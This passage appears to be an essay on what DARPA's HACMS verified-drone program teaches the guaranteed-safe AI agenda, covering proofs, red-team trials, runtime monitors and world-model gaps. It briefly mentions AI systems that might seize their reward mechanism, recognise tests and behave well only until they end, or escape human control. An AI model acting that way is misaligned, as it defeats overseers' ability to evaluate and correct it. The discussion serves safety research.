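# What defense verification programs teach efforts to build provably safe AI

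## What is a DARPA program, and what does guaranteed-safe AI want to prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Since 2012 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has paid teams to write software with such proofs for drones, helicopters and other vehicles, and has hired attackers to try to break into it. In 2024 a group of computer scientists proposed guaranteed-safe AI, under which powerful AI systems would be used only with a comparable guarantee. Its supporters look to DARPA for evidence that proof can work on real machines and for a way to organize the research.

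### How a DARPA program works

President Eisenhower founded DARPA, an agency of the Department of Defense, in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It runs no laboratories of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2021), about 100 program managers oversee a budget of roughly $3 billion a year and spend it mainly through contracts with companies, universities, nonprofits and federal laboratories. They organize the work into programs, each a funded effort with a stated goal and a fixed end date. Several teams work on a program, in competition or together. A program typically costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts three to five years, and it often funds different technical ideas at the same time, as Acquisition Talk's *DARPA's organization and approach to innovation* (2020) describes.

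A DARPA program starts with one program manager's idea. DARPA hires program managers from universities, industry and government for a limited term, typically under five years according to its *Program Managers* page. Kathleen Fisher, a program manager from 2011 to 2014, designed HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the program behind the verified drone and helicopter software. She describes the job in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021).

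A new manager first refines the idea until they can answer the Heilmeier Catechism, a list of questions that George Heilmeier wrote as the agency's director in the 1970s. The questions include what the program is trying to do, stated without jargon; how it is done today; how much it will cost; and what midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has worked. The manager then has thirty minutes to present the case to the agency's leaders and another thirty to answer their questions.

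If they approve, the manager writes a public solicitation, called a Broad Agency Announcement, that sets the goal as a challenge and leaves the method to the bidders. For an experimental spaceplane, for example, DARPA sought a booster able to carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days (DARPA, 2016). A committee of government experts helps the manager judge the proposals, and DARPA signs contracts with the winners, whom it calls performers.

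DARPA usually divides a program into phases. HACMS cost $80 million and ran for four and a half years, in three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, the teams had to hand over working vehicles to a red team of professional attackers, who checked that the vehicles still did their job and then tried to break into them (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). Between tests, the program manager visits the teams, follows their progress and looks for approaches that no longer deserve funding.

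Managers set milestones in advance, and the agency stops work that isn't serving its purpose. In 2015 DARPA ended development of a launch vehicle for small satellites, partly because tests had shown that its propellant was dangerously volatile and partly because commercial firms were cutting the cost of launches on their own. Even a successful program ends on schedule, and the agency then moves the money elsewhere.

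With a grant to a single investigator, by contrast, a professor chooses a question, asks for money and hires students, and the funder does most of its judging before the work begins. At the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of university computer science, program managers generally inherit existing programs, must convene panels of peer reviewers, and choose projects mainly by the panels' rankings, according to the Congressional Research Service. A DARPA manager may consult peers but need not, and can end a project midway if the agency's leaders agree. Fisher calls the solicitation a "meta-grant proposal", since the manager directs whole research groups much as a professor directs students. This allows a division of labor no single group could manage. In HACMS, one team supplied programming languages, another an operating system, and others the tools for analyzing the overall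 design, and all of it had to run on the same small drone. But a program run this way depends heavily on one person, who may leave early. Fisher, for example, ran HACMS for only its first half.

### What a proof covers and what it leaves out

A very small program is enough to show what these teams were buying. Take a function that receives two whole numbers, *a* and *b*, and returns the larger. Its specification consists of conditions on the result *r* that must hold for every *a* and *b*:

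*r* ≥ *a*, and *r* ≥ *b*, and (*r* = *a* or *r* = *b*).

The last condition is easy to forget, but without it, a function that always returned the largest number the computer can store would meet the specification.

Suppose the program returns *a* if *a* ≥ *b* and returns *b* otherwise. The proof has two cases. If *a* ≥ *b*, the result is *a*, which is at least as large as both inputs and equal to one of them. If *a* < *b*, the result is *b*, which is larger than *a* and equal to one of the inputs. Every pair of numbers falls into one of these cases, so the proof covers all of them.

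A test covers only the pairs that someone tries. Two 32-bit integers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, about 18 billion billion, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to finish. Testers therefore check a sample and can miss errors outside it. A programmer might, for example, write the condition *a* ≥ *b* as *a* − *b* ≥ 0, which is equivalent in ordinary arithmetic. The function would then give the right answer for 5 and 3 and for most pairs that anyone would think to try. But a 32-bit integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If *a* = 2,000,000,000 and *b* = −2,000,000,000, the difference is too large to store. On most machines it wraps around to a negative number, and the function returns the smaller input.

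Whether a proof would catch this mistake depends on how it models integers. If it gives them the computer's real limits, the proof attempt fails at the subtraction and exposes the bug. If it assumes they can be any size, the proof succeeds even though the program is wrong. Fisher and colleagues emphasize that the results apply only if the assumptions hold. They add that a guarantee may also be weaker than its users need, as with the function that always returned the largest number.

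Proofs about real software are far too long for people to check by eye, so researchers write them in a proof assistant. This software lets a person or an AI system build a proof step by step while a small separate program, called the checker or kernel, accepts or rejects each step. A correct checker rejects false proofs, so whatever produced the proof can be complicated, unreliable or even hostile. According to the 2024 proposal for guaranteed-safe AI, the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code, short enough for a careful reader to inspect in full.

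The checker is part of the trusted computing base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved. For the function above, this includes the specification, the model of arithmetic, the processor, and the compiler that turns the programmer's text into machine instructions. Verification researchers try to shrink this list. The team behind seL4, a small operating-system core with a machine-checked proof of correctness, went on to prove that the compiled program kept the meaning of its source code, so they no longer had to trust the compiler. Some unproved assumptions always remain. In HACMS, DARPA limited the work by assuming that the hardware was correct.

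The bugs found in CompCert, a compiler that comes with a correctness proof, show where errors can remain. In 2011 the programming-language researcher John Regehr reported that his random testing tool had found 325 bugs in various C compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues trace the CompCert bugs to a front end that the proof did not cover and to the model of the hardware. In the middle of the compiler, which was proved correct, Regehr's team found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler, despite spending about six processor-years looking for errors. These results are good evidence that proof works, and equally good evidence that attackers will target the parts that a proof does not cover.

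### The guaranteed-safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes seeking guarantees of this kind for AI. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers to warn of catastrophic risk from AI, and verification specialists such as Sanjit Seshia and Clark Barrett. It is a position paper that defines and argues for a family of approaches but reports no finished system.

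They worry most that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, permanently disempower humanity or threaten its survival. They give several reasons. People find it hard to write down exactly the goal they mean. Even with a correct goal, a system may learn something else in training, such as seizing control of the mechanism that gives it reward. In a conflict of interests, the more intelligent side has a large advantage. They also mention nearer-term harms, such as disinformation and unfair automated decisions.

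Developers now rely mainly on testing, which Dalrymple and colleagues consider insufficient for the most capable systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A clean test record also proves little about other conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a mishap, one may conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (The usual 95% confidence limit is looser, at about three failures per million miles.) Either estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to such cars. A capable AI system could also recognize a test and behave well until it ends.

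Their alternative requires a quantitative guarantee, which three components produce together. The safety specification states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The world model describes the system's surroundings mathematically and predicts what an action will cause. The verifier proves that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The function that returns the larger of two numbers needed hardly any world model, because its specification mentions only inputs and outputs. A rule that an AI must never cause a person to be harmed concerns outcomes, so checking it requires some account of how actions lead to harm.

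"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" allows a range of strengths for each component, ranked by how much safety an approach would give if it succeeded. The three scales are independent, so a 4 on one does not correspond to a 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
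| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, open to testing against human-made ones | Plain language that a black-box AI interprets | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models after a full audit by human experts | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties | Test templates with randomly varied content |
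| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Formal logic in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | The same search, with access to the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | Sampling that would reach every input if it ran forever |
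| 7 | | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | As level 7, with a known limit on what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which a full proof puts at zero |
| 10 | | | As level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* treats only levels 8 to 10 of its verifier scale as strong guarantees. It treats level 9 as enough for ordinary proofs, because people can rely on a small proof checker instead of reading the proof.

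A strong verifier cannot make up for a weak world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much the guarantee weakens. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a system proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a correct proof covering a thousand steps, the guarantee is about 99.9% if *ε* is one in a million, but only about 37% if *ε* is one in a thousand.

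Critics may object that the world is too complicated for any such model. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" replies that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. It also argues that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. This last argument proves less than it seems to, because an AI's ability to predict the world does not give people a model they can read and audit. The paper itself expects a trade-off between accuracy and readability in models of human behavior. For that case, it suggests modeling a person as a set of possible behaviors and having the verifier check all of them.

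How closely guaranteed-safe AI resembles the DARPA work depends on the task. In one example, an AI translates programs from one language to another. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain classes of vulnerability, and the world model is little more than the permitted inputs and a statement of what an attacker can do. A HACMS engineer would recognize nearly all of this. Another example is an agent for medical diagnosis. Its specification is to diagnose precisely and recommend effective treatment, relative to a model of the human body, but nobody has a formal version of that specification or that model.

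In principle, the AI can be built in any way and remain a black box, as long as the verifier can show that each of its outputs is acceptable. This works well for a translated program, because a checker can examine the program itself. It is much harder for a robot or a vehicle, where a neural network interprets camera images and chooses actions from moment to moment.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public funder modeled on DARPA, as Chemistry World notes. It runs Safeguarded AI, the largest known program in this field. Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's current plan, cites HACMS as its precedent and extends the aim to systems that contain neural networks.

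That extension makes the comparison difficult. The DARPA programs mostly proved properties of software that people had written line by line with the proof in mind. Guaranteed-safe AI needs guarantees about systems that get part of their behavior from training, and it is not yet clear which of DARPA's methods still work for such systems.

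## What did DARPA's HACMS program prove about its drone and helicopter?

HACMS engineers rebuilt the software of a small drone and a full-size helicopter, and hired attackers then spent weeks at a time trying and failing to take control of both. The proofs behind that result showed that large amounts of code had no bugs of certain kinds, that the drone ignored commands without the right credentials, and that a verified kernel kept trusted programs apart from untrusted ones. They covered only particular properties of particular parts, and nobody proved that either aircraft would fly well.

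The work ran from August 2012 to April 2017. *SMACCM*, a project history by Trustworthy Systems, the Australian group that built the seL4 kernel, describes an air team and a ground team. The air team had $18 million and consisted of Trustworthy Systems, the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the software firm Galois, the University of Minnesota and Boeing. It worked on a hobbyist quadcopter, which it renamed the SMACCMcopter, and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The ground team put seL4 on a robot and a self-driving army truck.

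### The attackers HACMS planned for

The HACMS threat model assumed attackers who knew everything about a vehicle, including its design and all its source code, but could not touch it. Fisher and colleagues explain that the program concentrated on remote attacks because a single one can hit many vehicles at once across a wide area, while sabotaging the same number by hand takes far more people and money. The program also assumed the hardware was correct.

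The builders narrowed the problem further. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) assume that an authorized operator may order a military drone to do anything, including crash. The software therefore checks who sent a command and whether it is well formed, but not whether it is wise. An attacker who steals an operator's identity gets the operator's full powers. Preventing jamming was also out of scope, since nobody can stop an enemy from broadcasting on the same frequency or flooding the receiver with messages. The builders could, however, require the aircraft to detect such an attack and switch to a response chosen beforehand.

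Before the engineers changed anything, the red team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves. By February 2013 they had taken control of every research vehicle in the program. Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to such attacks, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*, but the red team broke in within an hour through configuration and memory errors in third-party components.

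The same testers had already broken into both aircraft, so their later failures are stronger evidence than if they had seen only the finished drone. But both aircraft had weak security to begin with. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the quadcopter's manufacturer cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out, and the helicopter's designers had planned for accidents rather than attacks.

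### From a model to a working aircraft

The engineers began with a model of the whole system, written in AADL (Architecture Analysis and Design Language). The model lists the processors, the programs that run on them and every channel through which they exchange data. For each program, it includes a contract that states what the program may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its outputs, but it leaves out what happens inside the program.

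With contracts, software can check properties of the aircraft without analyzing all its code. The helicopter, for example, follows a military protocol that gives each ground station a level of control, and only a station at level 4 may send navigation commands. The mission computer handles communication with the ground. One of its programs decrypts each message and passes on only the authentic ones, a second checks the message against the station's level, and a third parses it for the flight computer, which flies the helicopter. Engineers used a tool called AGREE to try to prove from these programs' contracts that a navigation command could get through only from a station at level 4. If the contracts leave a gap, AGREE returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that breaks the rule, and the engineers can repair the design before anyone writes the code.

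A proof of this kind depends on each program keeping its contract, which has to be established separately. Cofer and colleagues allow testing as one way to do this, so a system-level proof can rest on ordinary tests. The proof also depends on how faithfully the model describes the running software. According to Rockwell Collins' final report on the project, *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the team assumed in the helicopter model, among other things, that one running task never interrupts another and that the software packs and unpacks messages correctly.

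Galois created a language called Ivory for writing the programs themselves. Most embedded software is written in C, which lets a programmer write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. An attacker who finds such a mistake can send an overlong message to overwrite other data or even insert instructions. Programmers cannot make this mistake in Ivory. Arrays have a fixed length, references always point to something, and programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses or request new memory while running. The Ivory compiler rejects code that breaks these rules and translates the rest into C, adding checks for errors such as numbers too large to store.

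Ivory at first covered only the code inside each program. Engineers still wrote the C code connecting the programs by hand, and Rockwell Collins reports that this "glue code" was hurting both productivity and the case for the software's safety. Galois therefore added a second language, Tower. An engineer uses it to describe the tasks and the channels between them, and the compiler generates the connecting code.

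The seL4 kernel then has to restrict the programs to the channels in the model. The kernel, about 10,000 lines of C, controls memory and devices for everything else on the computer. A program on seL4 can reach another program, a device or a region of memory only if it holds a capability, a token that identifies the object and what the holder may do with it. The kernel checks the token each time. Its proofs establish that a program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it or change data the policy does not let it change. Under a stricter configuration, they also establish that a program can't learn another program's data without permission.

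The SMACCMcopter's mission computer held the encryption keys in one small program, the only one connected to the driver that sends commands to the flight computer. The camera software ran on an ordinary copy of Linux, which was expected to have security holes. It could send messages to the encryption program but could not read that program's memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) argues that the mission computer's security therefore depends only on the kernel enforcing these boundaries and the encryption program working correctly, however flawed the rest of the code, including Linux, may be.

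A set of tools called Trusted Build generated the final software image directly from the model. A system of this size has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and setting up even one incorrectly could open a path that the model doesn't show. Generating the setup automatically avoids manual copying errors, but the engineers must still trust the generator.

Boeing could not rebuild its helicopter's software from scratch, so its engineers worked in stages, a process the program called a seismic retrofit after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes. They first moved the entire mission software, 87,000 lines of C++ with its Linux system, into a single virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this step alone adds no security, but it let the engineers split the software into several virtual machines, each isolated from the others. They then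 rewrote the critical parts (communications, encryption and mission management) as small programs in Ivory. They saved the most work by leaving other parts, such as the camera software, unverified in Linux.

### What the proofs covered

By the end of phase 1, the SMACCMcopter had about 80,000 lines of code that Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance, and the air team had proved three properties of the whole system.

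- The software is memory safe, so attacks that depend on writing or reading outside a program's own memory do not work.
- The drone drops every message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender.
- Every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the drone will eventually lead the motor controller to act on it.

The last property does not cover messages blocked by jamming, and none of the three guarantees that the motor controller will behave correctly. Suppose a programmer had used the wrong factor to convert a commanded altitude from feet to meters. The code would still be memory safe, reject every impostor, and act promptly on the operator's order, but the aircraft would fly to the wrong height. To rule out this error, the team would have needed a specification of correct flight and a proof that the control code met it.

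Most of the 80,000 lines got their assurance from being written in Ivory. According to Klein and colleagues, Ivory without further verification provides high assurance that a program won't crash or be corrupted, but not that it computes the right answer. It is fair to call such code "formally verified" in the sense that the language rules out whole classes of bugs by design. But that is a much weaker claim than the seL4 team can make for its kernel, whose C code provably does what its specification requires and nothing else.

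In phase 3, both aircraft got a geofence, a monitor that overrides everything else if the vehicle is about to leave a defined area. Fisher and colleagues report that the team proved the functional correctness of the helicopter's geofence and of the software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground. This was the closest HACMS came to proving where an aircraft would go, and it still depended on accurate position data.

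The strength of the evidence therefore varied a great deal from one part to the next.

| Part | What the builders established | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel, on both mission computers | C code meets its specification; isolation between programs | Leaks through timing; some proofs missing for some processors |
| eChronos, the operating system on the drone's flight computer | C code free of undefined behavior; scheduling correct in a detailed model | That the C code matches the model; isolation, which the hardware cannot support |
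| VxWorks, the operating system on the helicopter's flight computer | No proof | Everything |
| Programs written in Ivory | Memory safety and absence of several classes of bug | Whether most of them compute the right thing |
| Architecture model | System rules follow from the contracts | Whether each program keeps its contract |
| Trusted Build | Correctness of the communication code for seL4 | Most of the tool |
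| Camera software and its Linux system | No proof | Everything, by design |

Boeing needed VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of the helicopter's particular flight computer. Cofer and colleagues concede that this was "not optimal" but argue that the flight computer has no direct contact with the outside world, since every message has to pass through the mission computer, where seL4 runs. That argument is reasonable for remote attacks, but the software that keeps the helicopter in the air still depends on an unproved operating system, and a bug there could cause a failure without any attack.

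Even seL4 was not proved to the same extent on every processor. According to Klein and colleagues, the complete chain of proofs, from security properties down to the binary, existed in 2018 for only one family of ARM processors. For the ARM version that can host Linux as a guest, the team had proved that the C code meets its specification but had not yet carried over the remaining proofs. On 64-bit x86 processors, the kind found in most desktop computers, Rockwell Collins reported in September 2017 that the proof linking the kernel's design to its C code still had open assumptions. The helicopter's original mission software ran on an x86 processor. If Boeing kept that processor, the final flight in February 2017 used a kernel whose proof was unfinished.

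Gaps also remained between the layers. The proofs about communication code assume that the program at the other end is well behaved, so they do not apply to messages from the camera's Linux system, which the receiving program has to check itself. The proof for the program that hands out capabilities at startup covered a precise model but not the actual code. No theorem connected the kernel's guarantees to the security of the whole aircraft. Klein and colleagues describe that link as informal, although they think an end-to-end theorem is feasible.

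### Three phases of attack

The red team had unusually generous access. Fisher recalls in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it had the source code, the models and the results of the analysis, and that its members sat in on design meetings. The team attacked the parts that the engineers had rebuilt, so the results provide little evidence about whatever old software remained on the helicopter at each stage.

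At the end of phase 1, the testers had six weeks to disrupt the SMACCMcopter drone by radio and could not. A DARPA expert on such break-ins called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The drone had only one computer at that stage and did not run seL4, so its security came from Ivory and the strict checking of messages. It also did a little less than the original product, since only about 80% of the code for following GPS waypoints was in place.

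In phase 2 the team made the drone more like the helicopter by adding a mission computer running seL4, with the camera application on Linux in its own partition. The red team again failed to break in by radio. The engineers then gave the attackers administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as though they had already compromised it, and let them run any code they wanted there. After six weeks they had not escaped the partition or disturbed the flight of either vehicle. In one test they attacked the drone from inside the partition during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the drone kept flying.

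This was a more demanding test than the radio attacks, because a remote attacker who fails to get in never tests the internal boundaries. By starting inside, the testers directly targeted the property that the seL4 proofs describe, along with all the assumptions behind the proofs, such as correct configuration of the kernel.

Phase 3 extended the threat model to insiders and suppliers. On 9 February 2017, the helicopter flew from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and faced two attacks in flight. One came from a USB device, supposedly plugged in during maintenance, carrying a virus meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to divert the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The upgraded software stopped both. Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, who never touched the controls, while DARPA's case study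 lists two test pilots. Either way, people were willing to fly in the aircraft, which shows real confidence in the software. The flight is weaker evidence about unknown attacks than the six-week trials, because the team had prepared both scenarios in advance.

In its final report, the red team said it found "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises" in the verified components it assessed. It called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" and said this degree of resilience was rare even in hardened products already in service.

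Four years later DARPA invited anyone at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, to try to hack the drone. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* (2021) reports that visitors could do whatever they liked to the drone's camera software, but none of them took over the drone, which DARPA had kept from flying to comply with safety rules. The article's information comes from Ray Richards, then the program manager. Trustworthy Systems also celebrated the outcome, but it had a stake in the result, as Richards did. It is hard to give the result much weight without knowing how many hackers tried, how skilled they were or how long they spent. The HACMS red team had a far better chance of breaking in because it had the source code and six weeks to work.

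### Was the drone unhackable?

Air Force Magazine used that word. DARPA has come close to it in *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, which claims that a proof that software does what it should, and nothing it shouldn't, "implies someone cannot hack it". Fisher was more careful with reporters, calling the drone's software "mathematically proven to be invulnerable to large classes of attack", according to Fox News' *DARPA unveils hack proof drone*.

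The evidence supports her version. Memory errors, forged commands and compromised add-on software account for a large share of real attacks, and HACMS blocked them with a combination of proof, careful design and testing that few other products have had. But its threat model leaves out several other attacks. An attacker with stolen credentials can act as an authorized operator. Someone with a legitimate login can also bring the drone down by sending valid commands in a bad order, or a normally harmless command at a dangerous moment, and the drone will obey because its specification requires it to. Jamming can cut the link, and someone with physical access to the drone can do almost anything to it.

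The assumption that the hardware is correct turned out to be false in a way nobody on the program had planned for. In January 2018, nine months after HACMS ended, researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two design flaws in modern processors. Processors save time by predicting what a program will need next and doing that work early. Even when a processor discards the result, traces remain in its fast short-term memory. A hostile program can time later operations to work out data it has no permission to read.

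The seL4 proofs did not rule out timing leaks. Klein and colleagues note that the confidentiality theorem covers leaks through stored data but not through timing, which engineers have to deal with by other means. On an affected processor, the theorem still holds for the idealized machine it describes, but the real machine may leak. The most valuable secret on the SMACCMcopter was the encryption key. An attacker with administrator rights in the camera partition, which the red team had in phase 2, might try to recover the key by timing. With the key, the attacker could send commands that pass every check, and the third property proved in phase 1 would guarantee that the drone acted on them. This attack might not work on the actual drone, and the red team finished before the processor flaws became public.

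Real-time software needs a guaranteed upper limit on how long the kernel can take. The HACMS team calculated a limit of one millisecond for seL4 on an older ARM processor running at 572 MHz. For its newer processors, ARM no longer published the details needed for this calculation. Rockwell Collins warns that the limit is therefore not guaranteed on the chips HACMS used.

Neither aircraft contained a learned component. The drone estimated its own position and motion with standard formulas that Galois coded in Ivory, and its camera application looked for objects of a specified color. The camera software was the closest thing on board to the perception systems of a modern autonomous vehicle. The engineers proved nothing about it and isolated it in its own partition. According to Klein and colleagues, the worst a compromised camera could do was send wrong data to the mission manager, which oversees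 the flight plan and checks the data it receives. This isolation was enough because the aircraft could fly its mission without the camera.

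## What is guaranteed when only the software around a learned component is verified?

Unlike the HACMS aircraft, a self-driving car cannot operate without its cameras or the neural networks that interpret the images. Even if engineers cannot prove how such a learned component will behave, they can still verify the conventional software around it, called the software envelope. They can isolate the component, watch it with a monitor that can hand control to a backup, or place it behind a gatekeeper that accepts an output only with a checkable proof. These methods provide guarantees, and most of them need no proof about the network itself. But the guarantees depend on assumptions about the world outside the software, and if those are false, a system with a correct proof can still cause harm.

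### Isolation limits what a component can touch

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* illustrates seL4's guarantee with two programs, A and B, where A holds only the right to send B messages. Whatever A does, it can change only its own data, B's message buffer and the kernel's record of B's current state. The theorem covers any program in A's place, including a neural network that engineers retrain every night or that an attacker has tampered with.

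Suppose A is a network that chooses steering angles and B is the program that turns the wheels. The kernel stops A from rewriting B's code, but it delivers an instruction to steer into a wall as reliably as any other. Isolation protects people only as far as the permitted messages are harmless. A chatbot that can only display text on a user's screen may be perfectly isolated and still give dangerous advice.

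Monitors and gatekeepers also need isolation. If the learned component could overwrite the monitor's memory or use up all the processor time, the monitor would be worthless. The isolation HACMS provides is therefore a foundation for the other methods.

### A monitor with a backup controller

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s for industrial process control. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it traditionally combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, with a baseline controller that serves as the backup. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the baseline controller before the advanced one can cause an accident. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance.

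For example, a neural network might be driving a vehicle at 10 m/s toward a stationary obstacle. The engine can accelerate the vehicle by at most 2 m/s², the brakes slow it by 4 m/s², and a monitor checks its speed and distance from the obstacle every 0.5 seconds. The backup controller only brakes fully until the vehicle stops.

At each check, the monitor can leave the network in charge only if the backup will still be able to stop the vehicle half a second later. Its designers have to allow for the worst case, in which the network accelerates for the whole interval. The vehicle then covers

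10 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 5.25 m

and reaches 11 m/s. From that speed, the brakes need

11² ÷ (2 × 4) = 15.125 m

to stop it. The total is 20.375 m, so the backup must take over once the obstacle is nearer than about 20.4 m.

The proof that this rule prevents a collision works by induction. Suppose that at one check the obstacle is at least 20.375 m away. Whatever the network does next, at the following check at least 15.125 m remain and the vehicle is going no faster than 11 m/s, so the backup can still stop it. The monitor then applies the same formula to the new speed, and the argument repeats. The proof holds whatever the network's size, training or purpose, but it assumes that the engine adds at most 2 m/s², the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the obstacle stays still, the speed and distance readings are correct, and the monitor runs every half second.

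In the traditional design, someone must prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. Before a command takes effect, the software predicts where it would lead and checks whether the backup could still reach safety from there. If the check fails, the backup takes over and follows the escape route that passed the previous check. In the version David Dalrymple described in the original plan for Safeguarded AI (2024), the backup also takes over if the check runs out of time.

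Checking the actual command can make the rule less restrictive. If the network commands a steady 10 m/s for the next half second, the vehicle needs 5 m for that half second and 12.5 m to brake, or 17.5 m in all. The network can therefore stay in control a little longer than under the fixed rule. Mehmood and colleagues proved their architecture safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft. The neural networks flying the aircraft occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

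DARPA funded related work in its Assured Autonomy program. *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) describes the program as combining formal methods at design time with monitoring during operation. A team from Collins Aerospace (the successor to Rockwell Collins), Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota built a monitor around Deep Taxi, Boeing's platform for taxiing aircraft autonomously. The team simulated a defect in the learned component and showed that the monitor intervened to keep the system safe. This is weaker evidence than the HACMS trials, where independent attackers chose how to attack the system.

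### How a vehicle with a valid proof can crash

Now suppose that rain wets the ground and halves the braking deceleration to 2 m/s². Stopping from 11 m/s then takes 30.25 m, so the backup would have to take over at about 35.5 m. A monitor that still uses the 20.4 m rule may not start braking until 15.1 m remain, in which case the vehicle hits the obstacle at 7.8 m/s (28 km/h). The proof is still correct and the software behaved as proved, but the world model wrongly assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s².

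Other differences between the model and the world have the same effect. The table gives the worst case for each.

| What differs from the model | Distance at which the backup must take over | Vehicle's speed at impact under the 20.4 m rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4 m | No impact |
| The sensor reads 2 m too far | 22.4 m | 4.0 m/s |
| The obstacle moves toward the vehicle at 1 m/s | 23.6 m | 4.2 m/s |
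| The monitor misses one check | 29.0 m | 8.3 m/s |
| Wet ground halves the braking | 35.5 m | 7.8 m/s |

Engineers can add a margin for a known sensor error, but no margin is large enough if the distance comes from a neural network that fails to recognize the obstacle. That design puts a learned component back in the trusted computing base, so the guarantee from the monitor's proof depends on the network's ability to detect obstacles. Designers can reduce the problem by measuring distance with radar or lidar, which can detect an object without identifying it.

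The backup also has to be safe. Full braking is the right response to an obstacle ahead, but it may cause a collision if a truck is following closely, or stop the vehicle on a railway crossing. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can safely disable the controller of a moving car, so such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. Whether a state is safe depends on the traffic, but the proof of the 20.4 m rule does not account for traffic because its specification covers only the obstacle in front.

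Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI have two main answers to errors in the world model. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, gives one in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that the model doesn't have to be exact as long as everything in it is true. Engineers could model the braking as any value between 2 and 4 m/s², instead of exactly 4, and require the proof to cover the whole range. The monitor would then act at 35.5 m, and the vehicle would be safe on both wet and dry ground.

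But a wider range makes the vehicle less useful. On dry ground it would brake some 15 m earlier than necessary. Allowing for ice that cuts the braking to 1 m/s² would raise the distance to almost 66 m, and the vehicle could hardly move in a city. Engineers can always make a model safe by making it vague, but it is harder to keep it precise enough for useful work. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI researcher who declined to coauthor the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, doubts that anyone can do both for the systems the proposal's advocates care about. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called the claim that it can be done "risible". Engineers can clearly do both for brakes, because they can measure how grip varies, but it is doubtful that they can when the model has to include people.

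The other answer is to monitor the assumptions. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, a self-driving car follows a full set of rules in the situations its designers have modeled. Monitors check that the car is still in one of those situations. If it is not, a backup enforces a smaller set of core rules that rely on weaker assumptions.

Hatfield-Dodds approves of such monitoring but says it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. This objection assumes an unconditional guarantee, but the proof shows only that the vehicle is safe if the brakes deliver 4 m/s². Monitoring the brakes checks whether they do.

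The check also has to come early enough. If the monitor compares expected braking with actual braking, it will detect the wet ground only after the backup has started to brake, with 15 m left and 30 m needed. To detect it sooner, the designers would have to test the brakes lightly beforehand or measure the water on the road. They can do that only if they have considered that grip might change.

### Certificates and the gatekeeper

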